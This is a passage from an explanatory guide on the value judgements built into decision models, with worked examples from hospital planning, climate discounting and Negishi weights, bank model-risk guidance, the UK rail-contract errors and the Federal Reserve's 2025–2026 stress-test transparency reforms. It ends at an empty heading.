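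Agreement between forecasts is stronger evidence when they come from different methods. The National Weather Service values AI models partly because they work differently from physics-based ones and so give forecasters independent guidance, although both kinds rely on the same observations of the storm. For the city, daily counts from hospitals that the wave has already reached would be a better check than another simulation. If the council buys another simulation anyway, the reviewer should compare the two models' past errors, because models that erred in the same direction on the same waves are likely to do so again.

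## Finding the value judgements inside the model

Suppose the hospital counts from other cities support the reviewer's probability of 0.68 that the wave will pass 600 beds. The council still can't decide without also saying how much a death averted is worth. The £2 million in its calculation is a value parameter that somebody chose, not a figure from a hospital record.

### The price at which the vote changes

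If the wave passes 600 beds, the extra beds avert 25 deaths. At £2 million each, the expected benefit is 0.68 × 25 × £2 million = £34 million, against a cost of £20 million. At £1 million each, it is £17 million and the purchase fails. If *V* is the value of a death averted in millions of pounds and *p* is the probability of passing 600 beds, the council should buy when

*p* × 25 × *V* > 20, that is, when *V* > 0.8/*p*

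With *p* at 0.68, the switching point is about £1.18 million. A councillor who says £1.3 million and one who says £2 million would both buy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement.

The same formula gives the break-even probability, 0.8/*V*. The council has used 0.4 from the start as if it were a fact about beds, but it changes with the value of a death averted:

| Value of a death averted | Break-even probability |
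|---|---|
| £0.8 million | 1 |
| £1 million | 0.8 |
| £1.6 million | 0.5 |
| £2 million | 0.4 |
| £4 million | 0.2 |

A councillor who says £1 million would need evidence that raised the probability above 0.8. If the councillor's figure were below £0.8 million, no evidence about the wave could justify the purchase, so paying for a better forecast would waste money.

### Less visible choices

The value placed on a death is easy to find because it is stated in pounds. Other value judgements are harder to spot, such as the modeller's choice of which outcomes to count. Any outcome left out gets a weight of zero. Suppose the extra beds would also save the city from postponing 200 operations if the wave passes 600 beds, and the council values avoiding each postponement at £25,000. That adds £5 million to the loss averted. For the councillor who values preventing a death at £1 million, the expected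 benefit rises to 0.68 × £30 million = £20.4 million, which is just enough to justify the purchase.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined a program that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict patients' medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients picked automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

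The weights given to different groups can also change the answer. The council values every death equally, whatever the patient's age. It could instead value each year of life lost at, say, £60,000, which is also a defensible value judgement. A patient who would have lived another 15 years would then count for £900,000, which is below the switching point, and one who would have lived another 30 would count for £1.8 million.

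Officials often leave such weights unstated. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) describes a US National Academies committee that called for a "fair, equitable, and just" move away from fossil fuels. The committee did not define those words or discuss what to do if equity, jobs and health conflicted. Anyone who builds a model to carry out these instructions has to choose the weights.

An optimisation model can't run without value judgements, because its algorithm needs a single number to minimise. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) discusses a test of economic planning methods whose score adds up eleven components, including unmet essential demand, corruption and administrative cost. The test varies the weights at random to allow for disagreement about values, but this does not make the components' scales comparable. If one component can range from 0 to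 1 and another only from 0.4 to 0.5, the first can move the score ten times as far under equal weights. The paper also suggests treating rights as limits, so that analysts discard any plan that violates them before comparing the rest.

The choice of question is an even earlier value judgement. Saltelli, Puy and Di Fiore (2024), in *Mathematical models*, argue that models turn political issues into technical ones. When a company introduces a new technology and a model shows that it is safe, people stop asking whether they want it. The city's model has a similar effect, because councillors who argue about 400 beds may never ask whether vaccines or home care would be a better use of £20 million.

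### Discounting a loss a century away

Climate policy costs money now and prevents harm later, so its models need a rule for comparing the two. Most use a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *d* + *e* × *g*

Here *r* is the yearly discount rate on money, and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. Pure time preference, *d*, is the rate at which people's welfare counts for less only because they live later. At 0.1%, the welfare of someone living 100 years from now counts for 90% as much as ours, and at 1.5% it counts for 23%. Aversion to inequality over time, *e*, sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If *e* is 1, an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and if *e* is 1.45, about 2.7 times as much.

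The economist Nicholas Stern, who reviewed climate policy for the British government in 2006, used 0.1%, 1 and 1.3%, which give a discount rate of 1.4%. At that rate, a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years counts as about $249 billion today. Values of 1.5%, 1.45 and 2%, close to those in William Nordhaus's 2016 model, give 4.4% and about $13 billion. Changing Stern's values one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

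| | *d* | *e* | *g* | *r* | $1 trillion in 100 years counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern's values | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Faster growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Also more aversion to inequality | 0.1% | 1.45 | 2% | 3.0% | $52 billion |
| Also more pure time preference | 1.5% | 1.45 | 2% | 4.4% | $13 billion |

The first change halves the figure by altering the growth forecast, which can eventually be checked against actual growth. The other two changes are value judgements, so a minister who wants to know why two advisers disagree should ask for all three numbers.

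Nordhaus and Stern also disagree about where the values should come from. In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017), Nordhaus set them so that the model's discount rate would match the return on investments, which averages 4¼% a year up to 2100. Economists call this the descriptive approach. The argument for it is that a society that accepts 1.4% on climate projects when other investments earn 4% could leave its descendants poorer than they need be. Stern took the prescriptive approach, choosing the values on ethical grounds. Supporters of this approach reply that market returns come from people's decisions about their own savings, and are little guide to what the living owe to people not yet born.

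Market rates reflect only the combined effect of *d* and *e*, so even someone who accepts the descriptive approach can't work out the two values from them. With 2% growth, a *d* of 0.1% and an *e* of 2.15 also give 4.4%. But if growth fell to 0.5%, the trillion-dollar loss would count as about $111 billion with the earlier pair and $311 billion with this one. So the descriptive approach needs a value judgement too, at least for scenarios in which growth slows.

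These choices greatly affect policy. The social cost of carbon is the economic harm done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide, and US officials have used it to judge regulations with more than $1 trillion of benefits. Nordhaus's model put it at about $31 for 2015. With Stern's approach to discounting, the same model gave $197, more than six times as much. Someone who disputes the $31 figure may accept the model's climate science and disagree only with how it discounts future harm.

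### Negishi weights

Some climate-economy models divide the world into regions, so the modellers have to decide how much each region's welfare counts. Several well-known models use Negishi weights, which count the welfare of people in rich regions more heavily.

Negishi weights cancel the usual assumption that money matters more to the poor. Suppose *e* is 1 and one person consumes 20 times as much as another. An extra $100 would do 20 times as much good for the poorer person, but the weight on the richer person is 20 times as large. Moving money between them never improves the total, so the model keeps the present distribution of income. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) reports that in RICE, a 12-region model that Nordhaus helped to create, the weight on the United States is about 70 times Africa's.

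Modellers had practical reasons for this choice. The weights make it easier to calculate how competitive markets would behave. They also stop the algorithm from recommending enormous transfers from rich countries to poor ones, which Nordhaus and a co-author considered politically unrealistic, and they produce a single world carbon price, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in money. The weights may be all that a modeller needs to simulate markets, but people who treat the result as the best policy adopt them as an ethical view, usually without knowing it. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, found the weights "virtually unknown to most model users". Stanton also pointed out that these models are inconsistent, because they count a dollar as worth less to a richer person when comparing generations but not when comparing regions.

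Lang reran RICE with equal weights for everyone and made the ban on transfers an explicit limit in the model. The table shows the best carbon price for 2025, in dollars per ton, and the resulting peak warming.

| | Pure time preference 1.5% | Pure time preference 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights, one world price | $25, 3.00°C | $100, 1.84°C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29, 2.93°C | $121, 1.73°C |
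| Equal weights, each region with its own price | $5 (Africa) to $338 (US), 2.60°C | $23 (Africa) to over $600 (EU and Japan), 1.59°C |

Pure time preference has the biggest effect, multiplying the price by about four. The regional weights change a single world price by only 15% to 21%. They matter more when prices can differ between regions, because rich regions then make much more of the emissions cuts and, at the higher rate of time preference, total emissions fall by 21%. Testing the weights only under a single price would make them seem unimportant.

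Equal weights do not always favour stricter policy. Lang shows that they could lower the world price if poor regions suffered less from warming or bore more of the cost of preventing it. In RICE they raise the price, almost entirely because of Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth. When Lang set Africa's weight to zero and kept the others equal, peak warming returned to 3.00°C.

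### Can scientists leave the values to others?

Discount rates and regional weights are at least numbers that someone can find and change. Philosophers have argued for 70 years about whether values also affect the parts of science that look purely factual. Supporters of the value-free ideal accept that values influence what scientists study, but want to keep them out of judgements about what the evidence shows.

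Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Parker writes in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that we would demand stronger evidence that a medical procedure is safe for children than that a batch of shampoo bottles meets its specification. The chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is called inductive risk. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices made during research, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample.

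The city's reviewer faces a choice of this kind. If the records behind the fifth outbreak don't arrive before the vote, the reviewer must either keep or discard that outbreak. Keeping it gives a probability of 0.68 and risks empty beds, while discarding it gives 0.5 and risks a shortage. A council that values a death averted at £2 million would buy either way. But a council that values it at £1.3 million has a break-even probability of 0.62, so the reviewer's choice would decide its vote, even though it looks like routine data cleaning.

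Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject anything, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do with it. He added that scientists can't know how serious a mistake will be, because other people will use the result in different ways. *Managing Values in Science* (Winsberg, 2024) gives the example of a belt buckle, which might hold up someone's trousers in a classroom or be worn by a climber on a mountain. Someone testing the buckle can't set one standard of proof for both uses.

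That is a good reason to report 0.68 instead of saying that the wave will pass 600 beds. But Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports 0.68 has accepted the hypothesis that 0.68 is the right probability. Douglas adds that anyone who offers an estimate implies that the remaining doubt about it is small enough to ignore, and that judgement also depends on the consequences of being wrong. To reach 0.68, the reviewer still had to decide what to do about the fifth outbreak.

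Gregor Betz suggested in 2013 that scientists could hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. For example, the reviewer could say that the probability is 0.68 if the fifth outbreak is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. Councillors can accept that statement whatever their values. Manski (2026) makes a similar case from economics in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. He wants researchers to report the full range of results that the data and believable assumptions allow, and to let society decide what counts as welfare.

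However, a range may leave the council without an answer. In the central scenario, the five outbreaks are consistent with a need for anything from 560 to 1,600 beds, so the council's 600 may or may not be enough. If the reviewer gives no probability, the council needs another rule. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* mentions minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. The worst regret from buying is £20 million, for beds that stand empty. The worst regret from not buying is the value of 25 lives minus the £20 million saved, which is £30 million at £2 million per death and £5 million at £1 million. Under this rule, the council should buy only if it values a death averted at more than £1.6 million. Hedging therefore leaves the value judgement to the council, as Betz intended, but the council must also make a second one,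 the choice of rule, which here moves the switching point from £1.18 million to £1.6 million.

### When the choices are too many to list

The reviewer can report two results for one doubtful outbreak, but thirty such choices with two options each would produce more than a billion combinations. A climate model may also contain choices made over decades by people who have since left.

Eric Winsberg used this fact to argue against Jeffrey. Climate scientists estimate the probability of a given amount of warming partly from the spread of results across today's models. That spread depends on what modellers decided to include, in what order, and how they simplified it. The evidence often left these decisions open, and Winsberg thinks social values settled them, for example when modellers put more effort into predicting temperature than into quantities that few people care about. To correct for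 this, a scientist would have to know how every past decision affected the result, and nobody does. The blog post *why values and science* (2016) points out that these past values are "baked in" even if no scientist working today shares them.

In 2014, Parker raised two objections. First, modellers may choose to model a process because they already have the code for it or are experts on it, which are reasons of convenience rather than social values. Second, scientists don't yet understand the climate well enough to justify a probability of 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. Broader estimates reflect current knowledge better, and past modelling choices affect them less. The IPCC uses broad terms, such as "likely" for a probability of 66% to 100%. In 2007 its experts judged it likely that warming would fall between 40% below the models' average and 60% above it. If the average was 3°C, that meant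 1.8°C to 4.8°C. A different decision about how to model clouds 20 years earlier might have shifted the average a little, but the actual warming would probably still have fallen within so wide a range.

The first objection defends the value-free ideal better than it helps decision-makers. If a modeller left out nursing homes because the code was inconvenient, the forecast is as skewed as if the modeller had not cared about the people in them. The second is more useful, but a small change in probability can move a forecast from one broad term to another. The city's 0.68 counts as "likely". If the reviewer assumes that a faster-spreading strain also puts more people in hospital, the probability falls to 0.65, which counts as "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%). That category includes the break-even probability of 0.4, so a council that heard only the words would no longer know whether to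 buy. Katie Steele, in an article listed on PhilArchive, argues that science advisers have to make value judgements for practical reasons like this, because somebody must decide how to express an uncertain belief in the available words.

Parker and Winsberg later found common ground in *Values and evidence* (2017), where they argue that priorities set while building a model can influence the conclusions scientists draw from it, and that correcting for this is often infeasible.

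Jeffrey's reply is still good advice about who should do what. Modellers should report probabilities, and councils should decide how much a death matters. But it fails as a claim that the probabilities themselves are free of values. Betz's reply is stronger, because a wide range can allow for choices that nobody has listed. But the scientist needs an independent reason to think the range is wide enough, and the best one is a record of past errors. That record also shows in which direction the unlisted choices bias the projections. The US COVID-19 hub's central projections identified only 24% of increases, so a hospital planner should expect false reassurance from them, whoever made the decisions that caused it.

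Winsberg argued in a 2024 paper that scientists can't disclose their values in a self-contained statement for others to inspect, and that the public can't give scientists its values that way either. Suppose you ask an expert whether you can cross the road before a truck arrives, and add that you would rather be safe than quick. The expert can't use that information unless you say how strongly you prefer safety. Experts may also be unable to separate, even in their own minds, how likely they think an accident is from how much they want to avoid one. Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard have proposed that modellers involve the people affected in technical decisions while building the model.

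Winsberg is probably right that no list of values will ever be complete. The council needs to list only those that could change its vote, and it can find many of them by changing them and looking at the result. Public involvement is most useful for choices that would be hard to change later, such as whether to include nursing homes in the model.

### Listing the values and rerunning the model

The model owner should begin by writing down:

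- every number that prices or weights an outcome, and who chose it;
- the outcomes that have no number, and so count for nothing;
- for an optimisation model, exactly what it minimises and within what limits;
- the doubtful technical choices whose options err in different directions, such as the fifth outbreak.

A model's owners may not notice their own values, so the reviewer should look for what they have left out. *Unpacking the modelling process via sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) gives a seven-point checklist that helps with this. It includes looking for unstated assumptions, asking whether the model addresses the right problem, and checking whether anyone has understated the uncertainty to make a result look firm or exaggerated it to delay regulation of a harmful product.

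Next, the people who will answer for the decision choose several sets of values. They should do this before they see the results, or they will be tempted to pick the set that supports the vote they already prefer. The sets should reflect real disagreements. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024), for example, compares ways of choosing whom to help under two kinds of welfare measure. One is a weighted sum of everyone's benefits, and the other multiplies the benefits together, which favours an even spread. If one plan gives two districts benefits of 1 and 9 and another gives them 4 and 5, the first wins on the sum (10 against 9) and the second wins on the product (20 against 9).

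The owner then reruns the model under each set of values. For a simulation like the city's, this takes only arithmetic, because the bed counts stay the same and only their value changes. An optimisation model has to search again from the start, because revaluing the old plan would miss a better plan, such as Lang's regional carbon prices, that the algorithm might find under the new values.

For the city, four sets might give:

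| Value set | Loss averted if the wave passes 600 beds | Expected benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million per death | £50 million | £34 million | Buy |
| £1 million per death | £25 million | £17 million | Don't buy |
| £60,000 per year of life, 15 years per patient | £22.5 million | £15.3 million | Don't buy |
| £1 million per death and £25,000 for each of 200 postponed operations | £30 million | £20.4 million | Buy |

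The last row passes by only £0.4 million, so a small change in the probability would reverse the decision. The reviewer should therefore give both the decision and the switching point for each set.

Finally, the council publishes its choice. Two sentences are enough: "We valued each death averted at £2 million. Below about £1.18 million, we would not have bought the beds." A resident can disagree with that valuation without knowing anything about epidemics. Nordhaus's paper similarly gives the social cost of carbon at several discount rates, from $20 a ton at 5% to $128 at 2.5%, so readers who reject the author's values can still use the model. An institution's rules on review and disclosure should set out how to decide who chooses the values.

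### Trade-offs that an AI system has learned

Suppose the city instead asks an AI system whether to buy the beds. The system has learned from past decisions and from people's ratings of its answers. No line in it contains the value of a death, so the owner can't list that value and the council can't change it and rerun the system.

The reviewer can still estimate it with paired test cases that are identical except for one detail. The reviewer describes a purchase that has a 0.68 chance of averting 25 deaths, or 17 deaths on average, and varies only the price. If the system recommends buying at every price up to about £25.5 million and refuses above that, it is acting as if each death averted were worth £25.5 million / 17 = £1.5 million.

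That inference could be wrong, because choices depend on beliefs as well as values. Winsberg gives the example of a shopper who seems to prefer one cereal but actually thinks there is a spider in the other. The AI system might value a death at £2 million but treat the 0.68 probability as 0.51, which would produce the same limit of £25.5 million. It might also be risk-averse. To test for either, the reviewer can offer a purchase that averts 17 deaths for certain. If the limit rises to £34 million, the system values a death at £2 million when the outcome is certain, and the lower limit came from how it handles the probability.

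Other pairs can reveal weights that nobody would have approved openly. The reviewer can keep the deaths and the price the same and change only the patients' age or district. If the system would recommend spending up to £30 million to avert 17 deaths in one district but only £20 million in another, it is weighting the first district's residents one and a half times as heavily. The reviewer should run each case several times in separate sessions. They should also repeat the full set whenever the owner updates the system, because an update could change the weights without anyone intending it.

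Sometimes the answers won't fit any set of weights. If the system treats one 40-year-old as equal to two 70-year-olds, and one 70-year-old as equal to two 90-year-olds, it should treat one 40-year-old as equal to four 90-year-olds. If the tests show that it treats one 40-year-old as equal to ten 90-year-olds, the council has no consistent trade-off to approve or publish.

The council can also tell the system to value each death averted at £1 million, and check that the limit moves to £17 million. It would be simpler for the council to ask the system only for the probability and do the rest of the calculation itself, which is the division of labour that Jeffrey wanted. The system's learned values could still affect the probability. If people rated it worse for missing a disaster than for a false alarm, it may have learned to exaggerate the probability of disaster. The council could see this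 in the system's record, because events it gave a probability of 0.7 would have happened less than 70% of the time.

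## Independent review and public disclosure

The council's reviewer needed the model owner's help for most of the work of tracing the model's inputs, changing them and testing the explanations. An owner who thinks the fifth outbreak is sound can refuse to run the model without that outbreak, or can agree but send the results after the vote. Before a dispute starts, the council needs rules on who reviews a model, what the reviewer can demand and how much the public gets to see.

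### Effective challenge

US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for a review that can change a model. The term comes from SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on the models that banks use to measure risk and set prices. SR 26-2, which replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026, keeps the term. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who challenge a model need expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

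Each condition can fail while the other two hold. An epidemiologist who helped build the city's model has the expertise but is not independent. An auditor from the council's finance department is independent, but may not know that it is unusual for 40% of a wave's patients to be in hospital at once. A consultant may have both qualities and still write a report that nobody has to answer. This third failure is easy to miss, because the council can truthfully say that an independent expert reviewed the model.

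For the city, standing could mean the power to:

- see every input, its source and the owner's own test results;
- have the owner run the model on values the reviewer chooses, by a fixed date;
- report to the councillors directly, and not through the department that hired the owner;
- get a written answer to each finding before the vote.

A veto would give the reviewer more power, but a cautious reviewer could then hold up the beds until the supplier's deadline had passed. It seems better to let the council overrule the reviewer, as long as it publishes its reasons. The council should also choose and pay the reviewer itself. The same rules can let the councillors set the value of a death averted, with the reviewer checking only that the owner used their figure.

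The timing of an independent review matters as much as the reviewers' powers. The NGFS announced its independent scientific committee on the day the Kotz paper was retracted, a year after it had released scenarios based on that paper.

### What the bank guidance asks for

SR 26-2 divides the checking of a model, which it calls validation, into three parts:

| Part | What the bank checks | The city's equivalent |
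|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the design, assumptions and choice of data make sense | Asking why the 20% comes from other infections |
| Outcomes analysis | Whether past outputs matched what happened | Comparing forecasts with admissions in cities already hit |
| Ongoing monitoring | Whether the model still works as conditions change | Comparing the forecast with new admissions every week of the wave |

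Checking a model's theory is difficult when nobody can follow the model. The regulators accept that this may be impractical for some models, and that a bank may rely on measures of interpretability or on comparison with other models. A bank can therefore validate a neural network that its staff can't follow. But an explanation can misrepresent how a model works, and two models can share a mistake, so a bank that relies on these methods depends more heavily on outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with what happened. For a severe recession or a new disease there may be no outcomes to compare, which leaves a reviewer who can't check the theory with little evidence for judging the model.

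Validation normally comes before a model's first use. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it, but should then warn the people who rely on the results and either limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Similarly, a council with three weeks to act could use an unreviewed forecast to reserve beds, and wait for the review before paying for them.

Banks often buy models from vendors who keep the code and data secret. The Federal Reserve still expects a bank to understand how a bought model is designed, what data it is based on and how well it performs, and to keep comparing its results with what actually happens. A council can require the same things in its contract, and should do so before signing, while the vendor still has a reason to agree.

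Banks should also look at their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions. A bank that checks each of its climate models separately could miss that they all use the same damage function.

The guidance has large gaps. It is not enforceable, and the regulators state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is sensible for small teams, but an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than rigour.

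The SR 26-2 guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The regulators excluded both because they are new and changing quickly, and left banks to choose suitable controls. The guidance therefore gives little help to a bank that asks a language model for forecasts, even though language models are among the hardest to scrutinise.

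The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic of the kind found in spreadsheets. A public body should be wary of copying this exclusion, because arithmetic mistakes can be very expensive.

### The rail contract behind the Aqua Book

In August 2012 the UK's Department for Transport chose FirstGroup to run trains on the West Coast Main Line, the railway from London to Glasgow. Virgin Trains, which was already running them, went to court. In October the government cancelled the competition because officials had found serious errors in their own calculations.

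The errors concerned a scenario forecast. Each bidder had to promise a loan that would keep the trains running if the economy did badly, and a riskier bid required a larger loan. Officials calculated the amounts with a tool built for another purpose and confused figures that allowed for inflation with figures that did not, so the loans they asked for were too small. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending in the UK, put the cost of repaying the bidders' expenses at about £40 million.

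Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reviewed the quality of models across government and reported in March 2013. He found more than 500 "business-critical" models. He recommended that each have a named senior official responsible for it throughout its life, and that departments publish lists of these models.

In 2015 the Treasury turned the review's lessons into guidance called the Aqua Book. Its principles are that analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, and that analysts should understand and manage its uncertainty. Checking should be in proportion to the stakes. A later revision separates four roles: the commissioner who asks for the analysis, the analyst who does it, the assurer who checks it and the approver who signs it off. It also covers black-box models and AI.

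Separating the roles helps catch the kind of mistake that ended the rail competition. An assurer who had asked whether each figure included inflation could have found that mistake without understanding railways.

In *Financial modelling in government* (2022), the National Audit Office found that quality assurance still varied between departments despite the guidance. Analysis of uncertainty was often weak, so decision-makers could be left with a single figure and little idea of how far to trust it. Many departments also did not publish up-to-date lists of their business-critical models, nine years after Macpherson had recommended it. Without a list, journalists and MPs don't know which models exist, so they cannot ask for the assumptions behind them.

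### Seven rules for auditing a model

A department can check every sum in a model and still answer the wrong question. Sensitivity auditing, Saltelli's seven-rule checklist, can also catch this mistake. Saltelli and Funtowicz set out the rules in *When All Models Are Wrong* (2014). The right-hand column applies them to the city.

| Rule | A question for the city's model owner |
|---|---|
| Use mathematics to clarify, not to impress | Would the one-line formula support the decision as well as a model with 128 groups? |
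| Hunt for assumptions | Does the model assume that full hospitals send patients home no earlier than usual? |
| Look for uncertainty that someone has exaggerated or played down | Why does the range of 400 to 1,000 beds vary only one input? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before your critics do | What happens to the forecast without the fifth outbreak? |
| Be transparent | Could another team get 800 beds from what you have published? |
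| Do the right sums, not only the sums right | Is the city short of beds, or of nurses? |
| Test the uncertainties thoroughly, and together | What is the chance of passing 600 beds when every doubtful input varies? |

Stern's 2006 climate review illustrates the fourth rule. Its headline estimate was that climate change could cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output each year, and perhaps 20% or more. After Nordhaus and other economists criticised the discount rate, Stern's team published a sensitivity analysis in a postscript. Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres argued in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* (2010) that the estimates varied too much with the assumptions for the analysis to support the headline figures.

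The same analysis would have been more persuasive in the original review. A team that tests its assumptions after being criticised has a result to defend, so readers will suspect it of choosing tests that favour that result.

The rules don't produce a score, and two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same model. Auditors also can't apply the rules if they can't get the model's equations. Large American banks were in that position for years, with billions of dollars at stake.

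### Capital requirements from undisclosed models

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve's stress test has set each large bank's stress capital buffer, part of the capital it must hold. The buffer is the fall in the bank's capital ratio from its starting point to its lowest point in the severe scenario, plus a year of planned dividends. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-adjusted assets. If its ratio falls from 13% to 10% and its dividends come to 0.5% of those assets, its buffer is 3.5%, or $17.5 billion. If the Fed changes a model so that the ratio falls another 0.2 percentage points, the bank needs another $1 billion of capital.

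Twenty-one component models produce these projections. The Fed used to publish a description of their structure and a list of the main variables, but not the full equations. So a bank could see that its projected credit-card losses looked high, but couldn't show which number was wrong.

On 23 December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its stress-test models to public comment. Bank trade groups sued it the same month, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's report for a Chinese financial news site, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Banking Dive names the Bank Policy Institute as one of the groups that sued.

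The Fed published its proposal in October 2025. According to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a memo from the Fed's staff to its board (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), the public would get each model's equations, variables and coefficients, its assumptions and limitations, the reasons for modelling decisions, and the alternatives. The Fed would update these documents every year and invite comments on each year's scenarios.

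It would also invite comments on any "material" change to a model before using it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), a change would be material if it could move

- the projected capital ratio of any one bank by 20 basis points or more (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), or
- the ratios of all the tested banks by 10 basis points or more on average, ignoring whether each one rises or falls.

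Ignoring the direction prevents a change from escaping comment when its increases and decreases cancel out. If a change raised half the banks' ratios by 12 basis points and lowered the other half's by 12, an ordinary average would be zero, but the Fed would count it as 12 and ask for comments.

The Fed would judge each change separately, which leaves a second loophole. Six changes that each lowered one bank's ratio by 15 basis points could all escape consultation, although together they would cost the bank in the example $4.5 billion. The Fed asked the public whether it should add such changes together. An outside reviewer should ask for the combined effect either way.

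### Five comments

In October 2025 the Fed also invited comments on the scenarios for the 2026 test. It received five, according to its *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026). At least one came from the industry, as SIFMA (2026), a trade group for securities firms, and other associations mention their earlier submission on the scenarios in a letter.

Five is a small number for a test of 32 banks that hold much of the country's money. The public may not examine a model even if it is published. Academics have little to gain from checking hundreds of pages of bank-loss equations, while a bank may save a billion dollars by finding one mistake.

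One commenter tried to reproduce the Fed's paths for national output, inflation and other variables, but could not do so from the documents provided. This was probably the most useful kind of comment the Fed could have received, because nobody knows whether the published material is complete until an outsider has rebuilt a result from it. Outsiders did this for CovidSim in 2020, when they reproduced Imperial's figures.

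Public comment also delayed the use of new results, because the Fed froze the banks' buffers until it could correct its models. Fed governor Michael Barr voted against the freeze in February 2026. He wanted requirements to reflect the banks' latest risks, and called the delay the stagnation that public comment was bound to cause (Barr, 2026, *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*).

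### The final rule

The Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026. The board voted 6 to 1, with Barr again dissenting (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The rules largely follow the 2025 proposals. The public can comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, the Fed will base each buffer on the average of the two latest tests, both of which will have used models that were open to comment.

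TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, adds that the Fed will test banks with large trading businesses against two market shocks each year and count the larger loss. The Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements with little effect on the total.

Two provisions of the final framework came from public comments, according to *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026). On 3 December the bank groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

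### How banks can adapt to a published model

The main argument against publishing the model is that banks will change their behaviour to suit it. Suppose the published equations project a 4% loss on two kinds of loan in a severe recession. The projection is right for the first kind, but the second would lose 8%. The second kind also pays more interest because it is riskier. A bank with $100 billion in the first kind can move half of it into the second. Its projected loss stays at $4 billion, so its capital requirement hardly changes, but its true loss in a recession rises to $6 billion.

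Without breaking any rule, the bank has found where the model is wrong in its favour. This is much harder to do when the equations are secret, though banks can still learn something from each year's results. If ten banks make the same move, the test understates their losses by $20 billion, all on loans that will go bad at the same time.

Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, expects banks to do this, and also to make their balance sheets look safer for the test and then change them back. Barr also worries about a "one-way ratchet", in which banks object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about errors that lower them. Suppose the models contain ten errors, each worth 0.2 percentage points of capital. Five make the banks look too weak and five make them look too strong, so they cancel out. If the banks report only the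 first five and the Fed fixes them, the test will make the banks look a full percentage point stronger than they are, even though each correction was justified.

Barr thinks the tests were already becoming more lenient before the first comments arrived. If the Fed had used its new models of credit, market and operational risk in the 2024 or 2025 test, projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to $115 billion in capital. The Fed expected a new model of bank revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubts the offset will last, because the revenue model relies on the banks' own estimates, which they have a reason to make more optimistic.

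The Fed's own staff shared some of these concerns. Aiken and colleagues warned that disclosure could lead to a "model monoculture", in which banks stop developing their own views of risk and rely on the Fed's. They also warned that it could delay changes to the models while risks build up in areas where the test is lenient. The delay could matter in a crisis. During the pandemic, hotel occupancy fell further than it ever had in the models' data, and the Fed adjusted its commercial-property projections in the middle of a test. Under the 2025 proposal, the Fed would have to seek comments before making such an adjustment if it was material.

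A published stress test can still become outdated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a US regulator set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac using a test that *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013) calls "fully disclosed". The government had to take over both companies in 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen) found that the regulator never updated its model of mortgage losses while the capital rule was in force, and that its scenario for house prices was too mild.

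This case supports Barr's fear of stagnation more than the fear of gaming. The regulator's neglect and its mild scenario could have made a secret test fail too. But the case suggests that publication alone does not keep a model up to date, since anyone could have read those equations for years.

### The case for publishing anyway

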